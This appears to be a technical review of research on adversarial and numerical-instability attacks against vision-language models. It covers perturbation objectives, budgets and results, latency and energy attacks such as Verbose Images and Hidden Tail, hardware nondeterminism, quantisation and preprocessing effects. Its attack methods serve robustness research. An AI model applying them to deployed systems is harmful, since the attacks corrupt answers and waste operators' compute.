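TextVQA is the only dataset on which every model clearly got worse, with losses from 15% to 45%. Its questions depend on small print, which may be easier to disturb than the outline of a large object. On VQAv2, three of the four models barely changed. LLaVA lost 0.1 points, Janus-Pro gained 0.4, and SmolVLM2 lost 1.2, less than the 3.5 it lost to uniform random noise. With 500 questions, chance alone can easily move an accuracy score by a point or two.

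Caption scores are also noisy. When Wong and colleagues added random noise to COCO images, Janus-Pro's score rose from 0.466 to 0.506 with uniform noise and 0.519 with Gaussian noise. Its score on the optimised images was 0.454, slightly below the clean score but noticeably below the scores with random noise.

In the paper's examples, the altered answers are fluent and usually of the right kind. Asked what town a photo shows, Idefics3 answers Newark instead of Burnaby. LLaVA reads a Uniqlo sign as H&M, and Janus-Pro reads 9.0% alcohol as 3.0%. The captions are further off. SmolVLM2 describes a goat washing its face in a bathroom sink where a calico cat is drinking from the tap, and Janus-Pro describes an ordinary bathroom as a room with a dog and distorted McDonald's logos. The search had no target text, so nobody chose these outputs.

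Wong and colleagues suspect that exact matching misses some of the damage to question answering, so they also scored the answers with Sentence-BERT, a network that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. On VQAv2, the similarity between LLaVA's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.731 to 0.692, although its accuracy did not change. LLaVA may have been wrong about as often as before, but with wrong answers that were further in meaning from the correct ones.

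This doesn't work for POPE, where LLaVA's similarity fell from 0.890 to 0.856 while its accuracy stayed at 0.840. A yes-or-no answer can't be partly wrong, so the two measures should have moved together. For SmolVLM2 on VQAv2, uniform noise again did slightly more damage than the optimised image, with similarities of 0.706 and 0.713 respectively. The second metric weakens some of the null results but doesn't overturn them.

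### What a larger budget adds

Wong and colleagues also varied the budget, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and 200 samples from each of two datasets. The table gives the scores for optimised images and for Gaussian noise limited to the same budget.

| Budget | COCO, optimised | COCO, noise | VQAv2, optimised | VQAv2, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| 4/255 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.724 | 0.768 |
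| 8/255 | 0.947 | 1.22 | 0.712 | 0.778 |
| 16/255 | 0.912 | 1.21 | 0.708 | 0.779 |
| 32/255 | 0.917 | 1.23 | 0.710 | 0.762 |
| 64/255 | 0.899 | 1.24 | 0.712 | 0.773 |

Most of the damage appears at the smallest budget, 4/255. The caption score fell by 0.25 points at that budget, about 71% of its drop at 64/255. The VQAv2 score fell by 4.7 points at 4/255 and by no more than 6.3 at any budget.

Wong and colleagues take the uneven curve as a hint that instability builds up differently in different layers. It could also mean that the search can no longer enlarge the internal values, or that larger values do no further harm after a certain point. Caption scores alone can't distinguish these explanations. Plotting the size of the internal values at each budget would help show whether they keep growing after the damage stops increasing.

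The VQAv2 column is hard to reconcile with the main results. With the same model and the same budget of 16/255, accuracy fell from 0.771 to 0.708 on these 200 samples but only from 0.747 to 0.746 on the 500 images of the main test. The different samples may explain part of the gap, but neither figure reliably measures how much the method hurts LLaVA on general questions.

Wong and colleagues propose no defence. A network with a small Lipschitz constant would limit how much any change could grow, whether from an attacker or from rounding. But training a VLM with such a guarantee might take an amount of data that grows exponentially, which they consider prohibitive.

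### Why the image is the exposed input

A VLM takes an image and text, and Wong and colleagues regard the image as the exposed input. Text reaches the model as tokens from a fixed list, each with a fixed vector, so an attacker can replace one word with another, which a reader may notice, but can't slightly change a word's vector. Pixel values enter the model as fractions that can vary almost continuously, so an attacker can adjust every one of them slightly while the picture still looks the same to a person.

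*The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, ICLR 2026) reports that image tokens also have much larger norms (vector lengths) than text tokens inside these models. The measurements used 1,000 samples from three benchmarks, with image tokens measured as they enter the language model.

| Model | Average norm, image tokens | Average norm, text tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 37 |
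| Qwen-2.5-VL | 56.88 | 0.86 | 66 |
| KimiVL | 4.78 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 0.80 | 5.7 |
| Ovis 2.5 | 64.00 | 1.38 | 46 |

Two other groups found the same gap. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured norms on 5,000 COCO images with their captions. Image token norms ranged from about 10 to 1,000, and text token norms from about 0.3 to 1. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built nine VLMs by pairing three vision encoders with three language models. Image tokens had larger norms than text tokens in all nine, often by a factor of 10 to 100, and some exceeded 100,000.

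In the most extreme tokens that Krojer and colleagues examined, nearly all the entries were large, with standard deviations of up to about 11,000. The entries roughly followed a bell curve, so the largest of the about 4,000 entries in such a vector would be near 40,000, close to float16's limit of 65,504.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to how most transformers rescale token vectors. Each layer rescales a copy of the token's vector, computes an update from the copy and adds the update to the original vector. Nothing rescales the original, so its norm tends to grow from layer to layer. Image tokens pass through a deep vision encoder built this way before they reach the language model, while text tokens come directly from a lookup table.

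They argue that this makes image tokens slow to change inside the language model. If an update of size C arrives at an angle φ to a vector h, the vector turns by an angle θ, where

tan θ = C·sin φ ÷ (‖h‖ + C·cos φ)

and ‖h‖ is the norm of h. Suppose C is 1 and the update is at right angles to the vector. A text token with a norm of 1.08 turns by about 43 degrees, but an image token with a norm of 40 turns by only 1.4 degrees. In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL, image tokens did change direction much more slowly from layer to layer than text tokens. The difference was smaller in KimiVL and GLM-4.1V, which have smaller norm gaps. Ovis 2.5 is an exception: its image tokens are 46 times larger than its text tokens, yet the two change at almost the same rate.

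These findings may not explain the instability attack, because float16 has the same relative error limit for the large and small entries compared here. In a vector of 4,096 entries, a norm of 40 means that a typical entry is about 0.6, while a norm of 1.08 means about 0.017. Float16 can be off by up to 0.00024 on the first and 0.000008 on the second, so the absolute rounding error is about 30 times larger for the image token.

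However, Li and colleagues measured the size of tokens and how fast they change, not rounding error. Their results don't show that a model computes less accurately on image tokens, or that large norms explain why Idefics3 did so badly. The table doesn't include Idefics3 or the other two Hugging Face and DeepSeek models that Wong and colleagues attacked.

Li and colleagues added a normalisation layer after the connector to shrink image tokens to the size of text tokens, and trained two VLMs with it. The average score over nine benchmarks rose from 59.0 to 62.0 for the VLM built on Llama-3.2-3B. For the one built on Qwen2.5-7B, which also needed an adjustment to keep the training gradients from vanishing, it rose from 68.5 to 69.4. Running the instability search on these models with and without the extra layer would show whether large image tokens make a VLM easier to destabilise.

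## Is induced instability a new kind of failure or another adversarial attack?

Wong and colleagues call numerical instability an "orthogonal axis of model fragility". If they are right, a model could resist every adversarial perturbation and still be numerically unstable, so developers would need a separate test and probably a separate defence. If they are wrong, inducing instability is another way to make adversarial examples.

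They argue partly from how they make the images. A standard attack raises the loss on a particular task, whereas their search uses no correct answers and targets the size of the model's internal values. They also argue from what happens inside the model. They show activation maps, which plot how strongly a layer responds to each part of an image, for the first layer of LLaVA's vision encoder. FGSM and PGD leave localised distortions on the map, while the instability search leaves diffuse ones. The gap between float16 and float32 runs also widens as the search goes on.

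The instability paper doesn't compare its scores with those of an ordinary attack. FGSM and PGD appear only in the activation maps, and the results tables use clean images and random noise as baselines. Noise is a weak baseline. Malik and colleagues' plain white-box attack cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption score by 95% at 8/255, while the instability search cut it by 26% at 16/255, on a different sample of COCO images. The search does more damage than noise, which shows that it finds a real weakness, but PGD may exploit the same one.

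### Attacks that never use the correct answer

Surveys define adversarial examples broadly enough to include these images. Jiang and colleagues require only that the altered input stay within the perturbation budget and change the model's output. Jain and colleagues require an "undesired" output, and they include feature-space attacks, which push the model's internal representation of an image away from the original. Their formula for an untargeted attack does contain the correct answer, so Wong and colleagues are right about how researchers usually write the objective. But the method Wong and colleagues use keeps the usual pixel budget and white-box gradients, and they describe its sign updates as similar to iterative FGSM.

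Adversarial attacks have not needed correct answers for some time. Zini and colleagues' untargeted attack maximises the squared distance between the vision encoder's outputs for the altered and original images. It succeeded at least 93% of the time on four VLMs. Because the gradient is zero when the two images are identical, the attack starts by adding noise about a millionth of the brightness range in size. It does not use the question or the language model. On Qwen2.5-VL it took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the whole model had not succeeded after 20 minutes.

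In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison missing from the instability study. They gave seven attacks the same budgets and the same 1,000 optimisation steps on 100 photographs, and asked each VLM what the image showed. They scored the damage with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording the answers to the attacked and clean images share in the same order. A score of 1 means identical answers, so lower scores mean stronger attacks. The results below are for the largest budget, 0.005, which is little more than one brightness level out of 255.

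| What the attack maximises | Uses a target answer | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the answer | Yes | 0.217 | 0.329 | 0.259 |
| Distance from the clean image's internal vectors | No | 0.199 | 0.291 | 0.228 |
| Uncertainty about the next word | No | 0.274 | 0.336 | 0.390 |
| Alignment with directions that the model's layers shrink | No | 0.010 | 0.236 | 0.221 |

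The feature-distance attack did slightly more damage than the attack on the answer in all three models, though the two were practically tied for LLaVA on a second metric, which compares meaning instead of wording. Leaving the correct answer out of an attack's objective therefore doesn't make the attack weaker. It also doesn't put the attack in a different category, since Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues call all seven attacks adversarial.

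The attack in the last row is the most similar to the instability search, because it also optimises a numerical property of the computation. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which stretches some directions and shrinks others. If a matrix multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.001, information stored in the second coordinate practically disappears. The attack steers the model's internal vectors towards the directions that shrink. The method normally also includes a feature-distance term, but on Qwen2.5-VL the tuning gave that term zero weight. The search there aimed only at the shrinking directions, and the model's answers shared almost no wording with the originals.

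Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025) also target uncertainty in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*. They maximise the entropy of the next word, H = −Σ p·log p, where p is the probability of each candidate word. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and about 3.9 when fifty words are equally likely. With a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels, their images raised entropy to 2.3 times the level for clean or noisy images, averaged over four open models. They say the attack "destabilizes" the model's decoding, which sounds a lot like the instability claim, but they use ordinary PGD and present the result as an adversarial attack.

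### Attacks on length and cost

Some attackers try to make a VLM's answers longer, whether or not the answers are wrong. A VLM keeps writing until it selects a special token that marks the end, so an image that makes this token less likely leads to longer answers. Each extra token takes another pass through the language model, so the operator pays for more computing time and other users may wait longer.

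*VLMInferSlow* (2025) gives a typical example. Flamingo, an early VLM, captioned one photograph "a red public telephone box", which took six tokens. Given an altered version of the photograph, it produced 39 tokens about a sign on a street corner being a good example of what can happen in the middle of a city. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, an earlier white-box method called Verbose Images made answers 7.87 times as long on COCO photographs, averaged over four VLMs. *ChronoPatch* (2026) works only from a model's final responses, without access to its parameters. It increased response times on COCO by 48% to 293%, depending on the model.

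Long, rambling answers are easy to notice and would lower a caption score. *Hidden Tail* (2025) avoids both problems by keeping the visible answer about the same length while making the full output up to 19.2 times as long. The visible answer also keeps its quality, so robust accuracy could stay high while the required computation multiplies.

Jiang and colleagues list Verbose Images among adversarial attacks, so the term already covers images that aren't designed to cause wrong answers. Hidden Tail is a better example of a failure that accuracy benchmarks miss than the instability images are. Wong and colleagues measure the damage from the instability images with the same accuracy and caption scores that other robustness papers use, so a benchmark that included those images would detect it.

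### Earlier attacks that enlarge internal values

The instability objective has close precedents. Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, looked for a single perturbation that would fool an image classifier on most photographs, without using any photographs to find it. They maximised the average activation in each of the network's convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, and capped every pixel change at 10 levels out of 255. They reasoned that if every layer responded strongly to the perturbation, the signal from the real picture would get lost. Across five classifiers, the perturbations changed the predicted label for 44% to 82% of 50,000 test images.

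Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the method to other vision tasks and added a version that uses real images. For an image x and a perturbation δ, that version is

maximise Σᵢ log ‖lᵢ(x + δ)‖, subject to |δⱼ| < ε for every colour value j,

where lᵢ is the output of layer i. The instability search instead solves

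maximise Σₖ |θₖ(x + δ)|, subject to |δⱼ| < ε for every colour value j,

where θₖ is the result of operation k. The logarithm changes which layers matter most. Raising one layer from 1,000 to 1,100 adds 100 to a plain sum, while doubling another from 1 to 2 adds only 1. With logarithms, the same changes add about 0.1 and 0.7, so a few huge layers can't dominate. There are other differences too. The 2018 method finds one perturbation for all images and looks only at selected layers of a vision network, while Wong and colleagues find a new one for each image and include every operation in a VLM. The older objective is still in use, for instance in the background to *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025).

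Security researchers have also raised activations to waste energy. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) describes 2021 work by Shumailov and colleagues, who built images that increase activation values throughout an image classifier. Some chips save power by skipping multiplications by zero, so an image that produces fewer zeros makes them use more energy. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) calls such images "sponge examples". Researchers design them mainly to increase the number of non-zero values, whereas the instability search rewards large values.

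The instability search is also partly a feature-distance attack. Wong and colleagues justify it by arguing that when an internal value starts out small, making it as large as possible is nearly the same as changing it as much as possible. If a value is 0.1 on the clean image, pushing it to 5 moves it by 4.9. The two goals differ for values that start out large. If a value is 10, moving it to 12 makes it larger, but moving it to 0 changes it more. Part of the damage could therefore come from the same disruption that feature-distance attacks cause, rather than from rounding error.

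### Does rounding error cause the damage?

Some earlier attacks on numerical weaknesses caused failures that were clearly numerical. Wong and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Yan and colleagues that uses gradients to find inputs on which a deep-learning program fails, for example by dividing by zero. The program then crashes or returns an invalid number. But when a VLM answers "Newark" instead of "Burnaby", the answer doesn't show whether rounding was involved.

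One way to check is to change the number format. Wong and colleagues optimised images for LLaVA-1.5-7B in float16, then ran them in three formats, with 200 samples from each dataset and three repeats. The table shows the scores on clean and optimised images, and the drop between them.

| Number format | Largest relative rounding error | COCO captions (CIDEr-D) | Drop | VQAv2 accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
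| bfloat16 | 2⁻⁸ | 1.27 → 0.906 | 0.364 | 0.776 → 0.706 | 0.070 |
| float16 | 2⁻¹¹ | 1.25 → 0.912 | 0.338 | 0.771 → 0.708 | 0.063 |
| float32 | 2⁻²⁴ | 1.25 → 0.906 | 0.344 | 0.771 → 0.727 | 0.044 |

The limit on rounding error is 8,192 times smaller in float32 than in float16, so if rounding in float16 caused the damage, nearly all of it should disappear in float32. On COCO, the drop was 0.338 in float16 and 0.344 in float32, so the extra precision didn't help. The optimised images scored 0.906 in both bfloat16 and float32, although bfloat16 is about 65,000 times less precise.

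Wong and colleagues read the table differently, writing that scores on the optimised images fluctuate noticeably between formats while scores on clean and noisy images stay nearly constant. On COCO, however, the optimised images' scores vary the least between formats, with a range of 0.006, compared with 0.02 for clean images and 0.04 for noisy images.

Only the VQAv2 results fit their description. The drop there shrank from 6.3 points in float16 to 4.4 in float32, which could mean that rounding accounts for almost a third of the damage. But a gap of 1.9 points is about four questions out of 200, and the standard error of an accuracy score on 200 questions is about 3 points. Repeating the run three times doesn't reduce this error if the questions stay the same. Because both formats were tested on the same questions, comparing them question by question could give a more precise answer, but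 the table contains only averages. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Acceleration Cause Hidden Instability in Vision Language Models?*, point out that tests of compressed VLMs usually check overall performance and overlook whether the model still gives the same answers.

This table is limited evidence against the instability claim because Wong and colleagues optimised every image in float16, so it can't show what a search run in bfloat16 or float32 would find. Float16 rounding may also have distorted the gradients and steered the search towards certain images, even if those images cause damage in any format. And LLaVA lost far less than Idefics3 in the main experiment, so rounding could matter more in Idefics3. Still, the table shows that the images damage LLaVA's captions even when the model doesn't process them in float16.

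Wong and colleagues accept much of this. They conclude that higher precision alone won't fix the problem, and they attribute the remaining damage to functional sensitivity. But ordinary adversarial examples exploit functional sensitivity too. A PGD image works because small changes to the pixels cause a large change in the model's output. If the damage comes from functional sensitivity, "numerical instability" is a new name for something adversarial benchmarks already look for.

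### Do larger values make the computation less accurate?

The widening gap between float16 and float32 runs is their most direct evidence for a numerical mechanism. But they measure that gap by summing absolute differences, which grow with the size of the values even when the relative error stays the same. The search rewards larger values, so we should expect the sum to increase somewhat whatever happens to the answers.

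Normalisation layers, which appear throughout a transformer, remove much of the effect of scale by dividing a vector by a measure of its own size. Dividing an entry of 2 with an error of 0.001 by 2 gives 1 with an error of 0.0005, and dividing an entry of 200 with an error of 0.1 by 200 gives the same result. The upper bound on rounding error can therefore grow a hundredfold while the next layer's input stays just as accurate.

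However, normalisation doesn't always help. Some normalisation layers subtract the vector's average first, and rounding can do harm if the entries share a large offset. Float16 stores 1,000.3 as 1,000.5 and 1,000.1 as 1,000, so a difference of 0.2 becomes 0.5 before the layer starts. Scale can also matter for reasons unrelated to rounding. Li and colleagues found that large image tokens change direction slowly in language models that normalise only a copy of each vector. An image that enlarged those tokens further might make the language model worse at processing them.

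Ordinary attacks might also widen the gap between formats. *CIFS* (2021) tested a small image classifier, ResNet-18, on images altered by ten steps of PGD at 8/255. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022), which covers the same line of work, reports that around 150 of the 512 channels in a late layer responded much more strongly to attacked images than to clean ones. These measurements are relative to the strongest channel and come from a much simpler network, so they don't prove that PGD enlarges values in a VLM. They do make it plausible, and Wong and colleagues plot no curve for PGD images that would rule it out.

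The activation maps have the same problem. The search directly rewards larger values in many layers, including the first encoder layer, so a diffuse response there may be a result of the objective. Attacks with different objectives will produce different perturbations, and probably different maps. A map from the first layer also reveals little about where the answer went wrong, since nearly all of the computation comes later.

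Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues have evidence suggesting that attacks may do most of their damage by destroying information about the picture rather than by amplifying errors. On Qwen2.5-VL, steering the internal vectors towards directions that the layers shrink did severe damage, while steering them towards directions that the layers amplify did only a little. In images from the ordinary feature-distance attack, the vectors entering certain layers had also shifted towards the shrinking directions, although the attack's objective has no term that rewards this. These results don't refute the instability account, because steering a vector towards an amplifying direction is different from making all the values large, and nobody has measured these directions for the instability images.

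### What would settle the question

Wong and colleagues add something new by turning a bound on rounding error into an objective that covers every operation in a VLM, and by tracking the difference between number formats during the search. Older attacks that raise activations aimed to cause wrong predictions or increase energy use, so they didn't need to consider rounding. Wong and colleagues' results also give developers a reason to check models for sensitivity that random noise doesn't reveal. But the objective belongs to an established family of label-free attacks, and the results don't establish a separate mechanism.

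One experiment could show whether induced instability is a new kind of failure or another adversarial attack. It would use the same photographs and models, starting with Idefics3, where the damage was greatest, and make three sets of images within 16/255: one with the instability search, one with PGD on the task loss and one with a feature-distance attack. PGD would probably do far more damage, so the experiment would reduce its budget until all three sets lowered the score equally in float16. It would then run every image in float32 and record the rounding error, both absolute and relative to the size of each value. It would also repeat the instability search in float32 to answer the objection about float16.

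If rounding drives the damage, the instability images should recover much of their lost score in float32, while the matched PGD images should recover little. The instability images should also have a higher relative error in float16. If all three sets recover equally little, the instability search is an adversarial attack with an unusual objective, and a benchmark could include it. The results could also be mixed. If rounding matters for Idefics3 but not for LLaVA, for example, developers would need to test each model in the number format they plan to deploy.

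## Can the same image get a different answer when only the computing setup changes?

Yes, a VLM can answer the same question about the same image differently when only the computing setup changes, even if nothing in the software is deliberately random. Evaluators usually run VLMs with greedy decoding, which picks the highest-scoring token at every step and so should always give the same answer. The answer may still change because the scores depend slightly on the computer that calculates them. Most measurements of this effect come from text-only language models, which are the same kind of network as the language model inside a VLM. The evidence on VLMs mainly concerns coarser number formats and the software that prepares the image.

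### Why the order of addition matters

Yuan and colleagues show that the order of addition can change a total, with the example of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then also rounds back to 1. In float32, both orders give the same total.

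Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, where each output is a sum of up to thousands of products. Graphics processors split such a sum into pieces, add up the pieces in parallel and combine the subtotals. Software libraries have many programs for doing this, called kernels, and choose among them for speed, based partly on the batch size. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that serving software groups requests that arrive at about the same time, so the same question can be summed in different ways on a quiet server and a busy one. The effect was erratic in a small demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026). Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, gave the same answer to one prompt when it ran alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but in a batch of 8 its answer differed from the 58th token onwards.

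The type of processor matters too. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same automatic tuning on three types of NVIDIA processor, and it picked the same kernel settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Large models add another source of variation because operators split them across several processors, each of which adds up its own share. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the number of processors, from one to two, four or eight, changed the outputs of Qwen3-8B.

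These differences start very small because most kernels add in float32 even when the model runs in a 16-bit format. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) traced most of the error to the step where a kernel rounds its result back to 16 bits for output. Two totals that differ by one part in ten million usually round to the same value, but if they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, they end up a whole bfloat16 step apart.

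### How a near-tie changes an answer

Suppose a VLM is asked what the walls in the kitchen photo are made of, and it scores "tile" at 12.03 and "brick" at 12.02. Neighbouring bfloat16 values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so both scores round to 12.0 and the answers tie. In float16 the gap is only about 0.008, so the scores round to about 12.031 and 12.023, and "tile" still scores higher.

Software usually breaks a tie by taking whichever token comes first in the vocabulary, so the bfloat16 model may answer "brick". If another processor adds in a different order, it might get 12.032 for "tile", a difference of only 0.002. That is just past the rounding boundary at 12.03125, so the score rounds up to 12.0625 and the answer changes to "tile".

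In a longer answer, the change then spreads to later words. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then repeated them in mixed traffic. The two answers to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs diverged again almost immediately.

Cooper and colleagues measured how often such ties arise, using 2.6 million tokens from three text-only models. The median gap between the top two scores ranged from 4 to 19 across the models, which is far too wide for rounding to matter. But about 1% of the gaps were below 0.1. In bfloat16, moving to another type of processor typically changed the gap by 0.063, about one rounding step for scores near 12.

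Those figures imply that a change of processor flips roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of tokens. If p is that probability and L is the number of tokens in the answer, the chance of at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at 0.2%, this comes to 1% for a 5-token answer, 6% for a 30-token caption and 98% for 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Short answers on a test like VQAv2 should therefore be fairly stable, but the output of a VLM that reasons at length before answering should not be. This assumes that near-ties are as common in VLMs as in text-only models, which we can't tell from these measurements.

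### How much do scores move?

Yuan and colleagues tested four text-only models with greedy decoding in 12 setups, combining two types of NVIDIA processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups, in percentage points, for two of the models.

| Model and test | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
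| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 9% variation comes from the 9.15. Because that is a standard deviation, the best and worst of the 12 setups must have been at least 17 points apart. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's score varied by about one point, although more than 90% of its bfloat16 answers differed in wording somewhere among the 12 setups. Most of these differences either left the final answer unchanged or cancelled out in the score. In float32, only 2.2% of the answers differed in wording.

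Zhu and colleagues compared final answers instead of wording. On 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems, the answers of five text-only models differed from a float32 reference 8% to 17% of the time in bfloat16 and 4% to 6% of the time in float16. When a model assigns diagnosis codes, a different answer 8% of the time matters even if the average score stays the same.

Differences that appear to come from the hardware can have another cause. Llama-3.2's standard prompt includes the current date, so when Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, the model received different prompts on different processors. This produced apparent differences between processors on up to 37.6% of problems, until they used the same date in every prompt.

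### What repeatable answers cost

Running everything in float32 nearly solves the problem, but Zhu and colleagues found that it made each token take 4.2 to 13.1 times as long. Yuan and colleagues proposed a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the model's parameters in 16 bits and converts them to float32 just before each calculation. Four newer fixes are meant to add less overhead, but all were tested on text-only models.

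| Fix | How it works | What it keeps the same | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 (Gond and colleagues) | Generates text normally, then rechecks it in blocks of fixed size | The text, whatever the batch size, on one type of processor | 2% lower throughput when 1 request in 11 needs it |
| ReproFuse (Cooper and colleagues) | Fixes the order of addition in matrix multiplications | The text, on three NVIDIA processor types, in all but one of 12 tests | Runs 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |
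| HEAL (Zhu and colleagues) | Keeps extra digits by splitting a number into two 16-bit parts | At least 99.9% of final answers, on NVIDIA and AMD processors | 70% to 120% more time per token |
| TBIK (Zhang and colleagues) | Adds in the same tree-shaped order on any number of processors | The text, on one to eight processors | 22% to 63% more time |

LLM-42 relies on flips being rare. It lets the model write a few dozen tokens at full speed, then reruns them through the model in a fixed-size block, so the additions always happen in the same order. If a token comes out differently, LLM-42 discards everything after the last match and continues from the rechecked version. Only requests that need repeatable answers require this extra work. SGLang, a widely used serving program, has a deterministic mode that slows every request in the batch, and in the same test with 11 requests it cut throughput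 by more than half.

Zhu and colleagues argue that bit-for-bit agreement is unnecessary because flips become rare once the accumulated error falls below a threshold. Cooper and colleagues, however, find no safe threshold, because near-ties occur at every scale. Cutting the noise tenfold cuts flips about tenfold but never eliminates them. HEAL's results fit both accounts, since its flip rate is very low (0.06% to 0.10%) but not zero. That is good enough for comparing two benchmark scores, but an auditor who has to replay one particular answer may need an exact match.

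None of these fixes makes a model more accurate, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time (*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, 2026).

### Noise and loss in compressed VLMs

Quantisation stores a model's parameters in fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on a smaller processor. Unlike a change in batch size, it changes the parameters themselves, always in the same way, so its errors can push answers in one direction instead of scattering them.

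Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *GHOST-Q*, compared three VLMs of about 8 billion parameters in float16, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. They asked each version the same 25,667 questions and recorded every answer flip between correct and wrong. The two directions have to be counted separately. With n questions, of which b go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right,

change in accuracy = (c − b) ÷ n, and flip rate = (b + c) ÷ n.

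Random flips make b and c about equal, and chance alone typically leaves a difference between them of around √(b + c).

The 4-bit version of Idefics3-8B shows why average accuracy isn't enough. Its accuracy rose by 0.4 points on MMStar, a general test of 1,500 questions. On POPE, which has 9,000 yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, its accuracy fell by only 1.24 points, but 257 correct answers became wrong and 145 wrong ones became correct. Chance would explain a difference of about 20 between those counts, and the actual difference was 112, so the 4-bit version had become worse at this task.

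Of the 36 comparisons, 10 showed a statistically reliable change, and 5 of these were improvements. Qwen3-VL-8B run at 8-bit precision lost 4 correct answers and gained 52 on one set of questions about which objects are present. Of the 10 changes, 9 were on tests of whether the model describes things that aren't there, so a general test like MMStar would have missed nearly all of them.

Wong and colleagues' optimised images lowered Idefics3's POPE score by 11.7 points. Storing the model's parameters in a quarter of the bits lowered its score on ordinary images by about a tenth as much. Because such coarse rounding has little effect on ordinary images, Idefics3's float16 arithmetic is less likely to be fragile in general, but this doesn't show what happens on images built to enlarge rounding errors.

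Compressing the model's internal values as well can do more damage. In examples from *Beyond Reconstruction Loss in Post-Training Quantization* (2026), existing methods that store parameters in 4 bits and internal values in 8 made VLMs give specific wrong answers about unclear photographs that didn't contain the answer. These examples were chosen to promote the paper's own method, so they show the kind of error but not how common it is.

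Quantisation can also improve a model's performance. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) ran more than 700,000 tests on models such as CLIP, which don't write answers. Quantisation sometimes improved both accuracy and resistance to image noise, but not resistance to a change in the type of picture. The researchers suggest that it weakens the finer, less reliable patterns that a model uses. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a compressed VLM is a slightly worse copy of the original.

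### The software between the file and the model

Before an image reaches a VLM, software decodes the file, resizes the picture and rescales its colour values. Each step can be done in several reasonable ways, and the method used in deployment may differ from the one used in training.

The same JPEG file can produce different pixels in different programs, because the JPEG standard doesn't require them to decode it identically. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) shows this happening with two common Python libraries, PIL and OpenCV. Resizing code also differs, even between two libraries that nominally use the same method. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that image models lose accuracy when they're run with a different decoder from the one used in training.

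Outright mistakes in preparing the image lower accuracy more. If software passes the colours in the order blue, green, red to a model that expects red, green, blue, the model receives a red stop sign as blue. *ML-EXray* (2021) introduced mistakes of this kind one at a time into image classifiers built for phones. Giving the model colour values on the wrong scale could lower accuracy by up to 20%. The model still returns a plausible label, and the program doesn't crash or show an error message.

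Those figures come from classifiers. Many newer VLMs also cut large images into tiles, and the number of tiles depends on the image's dimensions. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLMs on pairs of images that differed by one pixel in height or width. When that pixel also changed the tiling or the grid of image tokens, answers switched between right and wrong 5.6 percentage points more often than when it didn't. In one case, MiniCPM-V-4.5 went from four tiles to two, and its answer changed from "24" to "1".

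A one-pixel resize also alters the picture, so Lin and colleagues then kept the image fixed and forced a different tiling or grid. In all four model families they tested this way, changing this setting caused more flips than changing the image, by 3.6 to 7.9 points. Because only the image's preparation differed, this is the clearest VLM evidence that the setup alone can change an answer.

These flips are partly noise and partly a loss of accuracy. Always using the larger number of tiles raised accuracy by 3.0 points for MiniCPM and 2.0 for LLaVA-NeXT, but required 38% and 24% more image tokens, respectively. Qwen3-VL didn't benefit from either choice. In 59% of 300 errors caused by the setting, the model could still read the correct text when told exactly what to read, so the detail hadn't disappeared.

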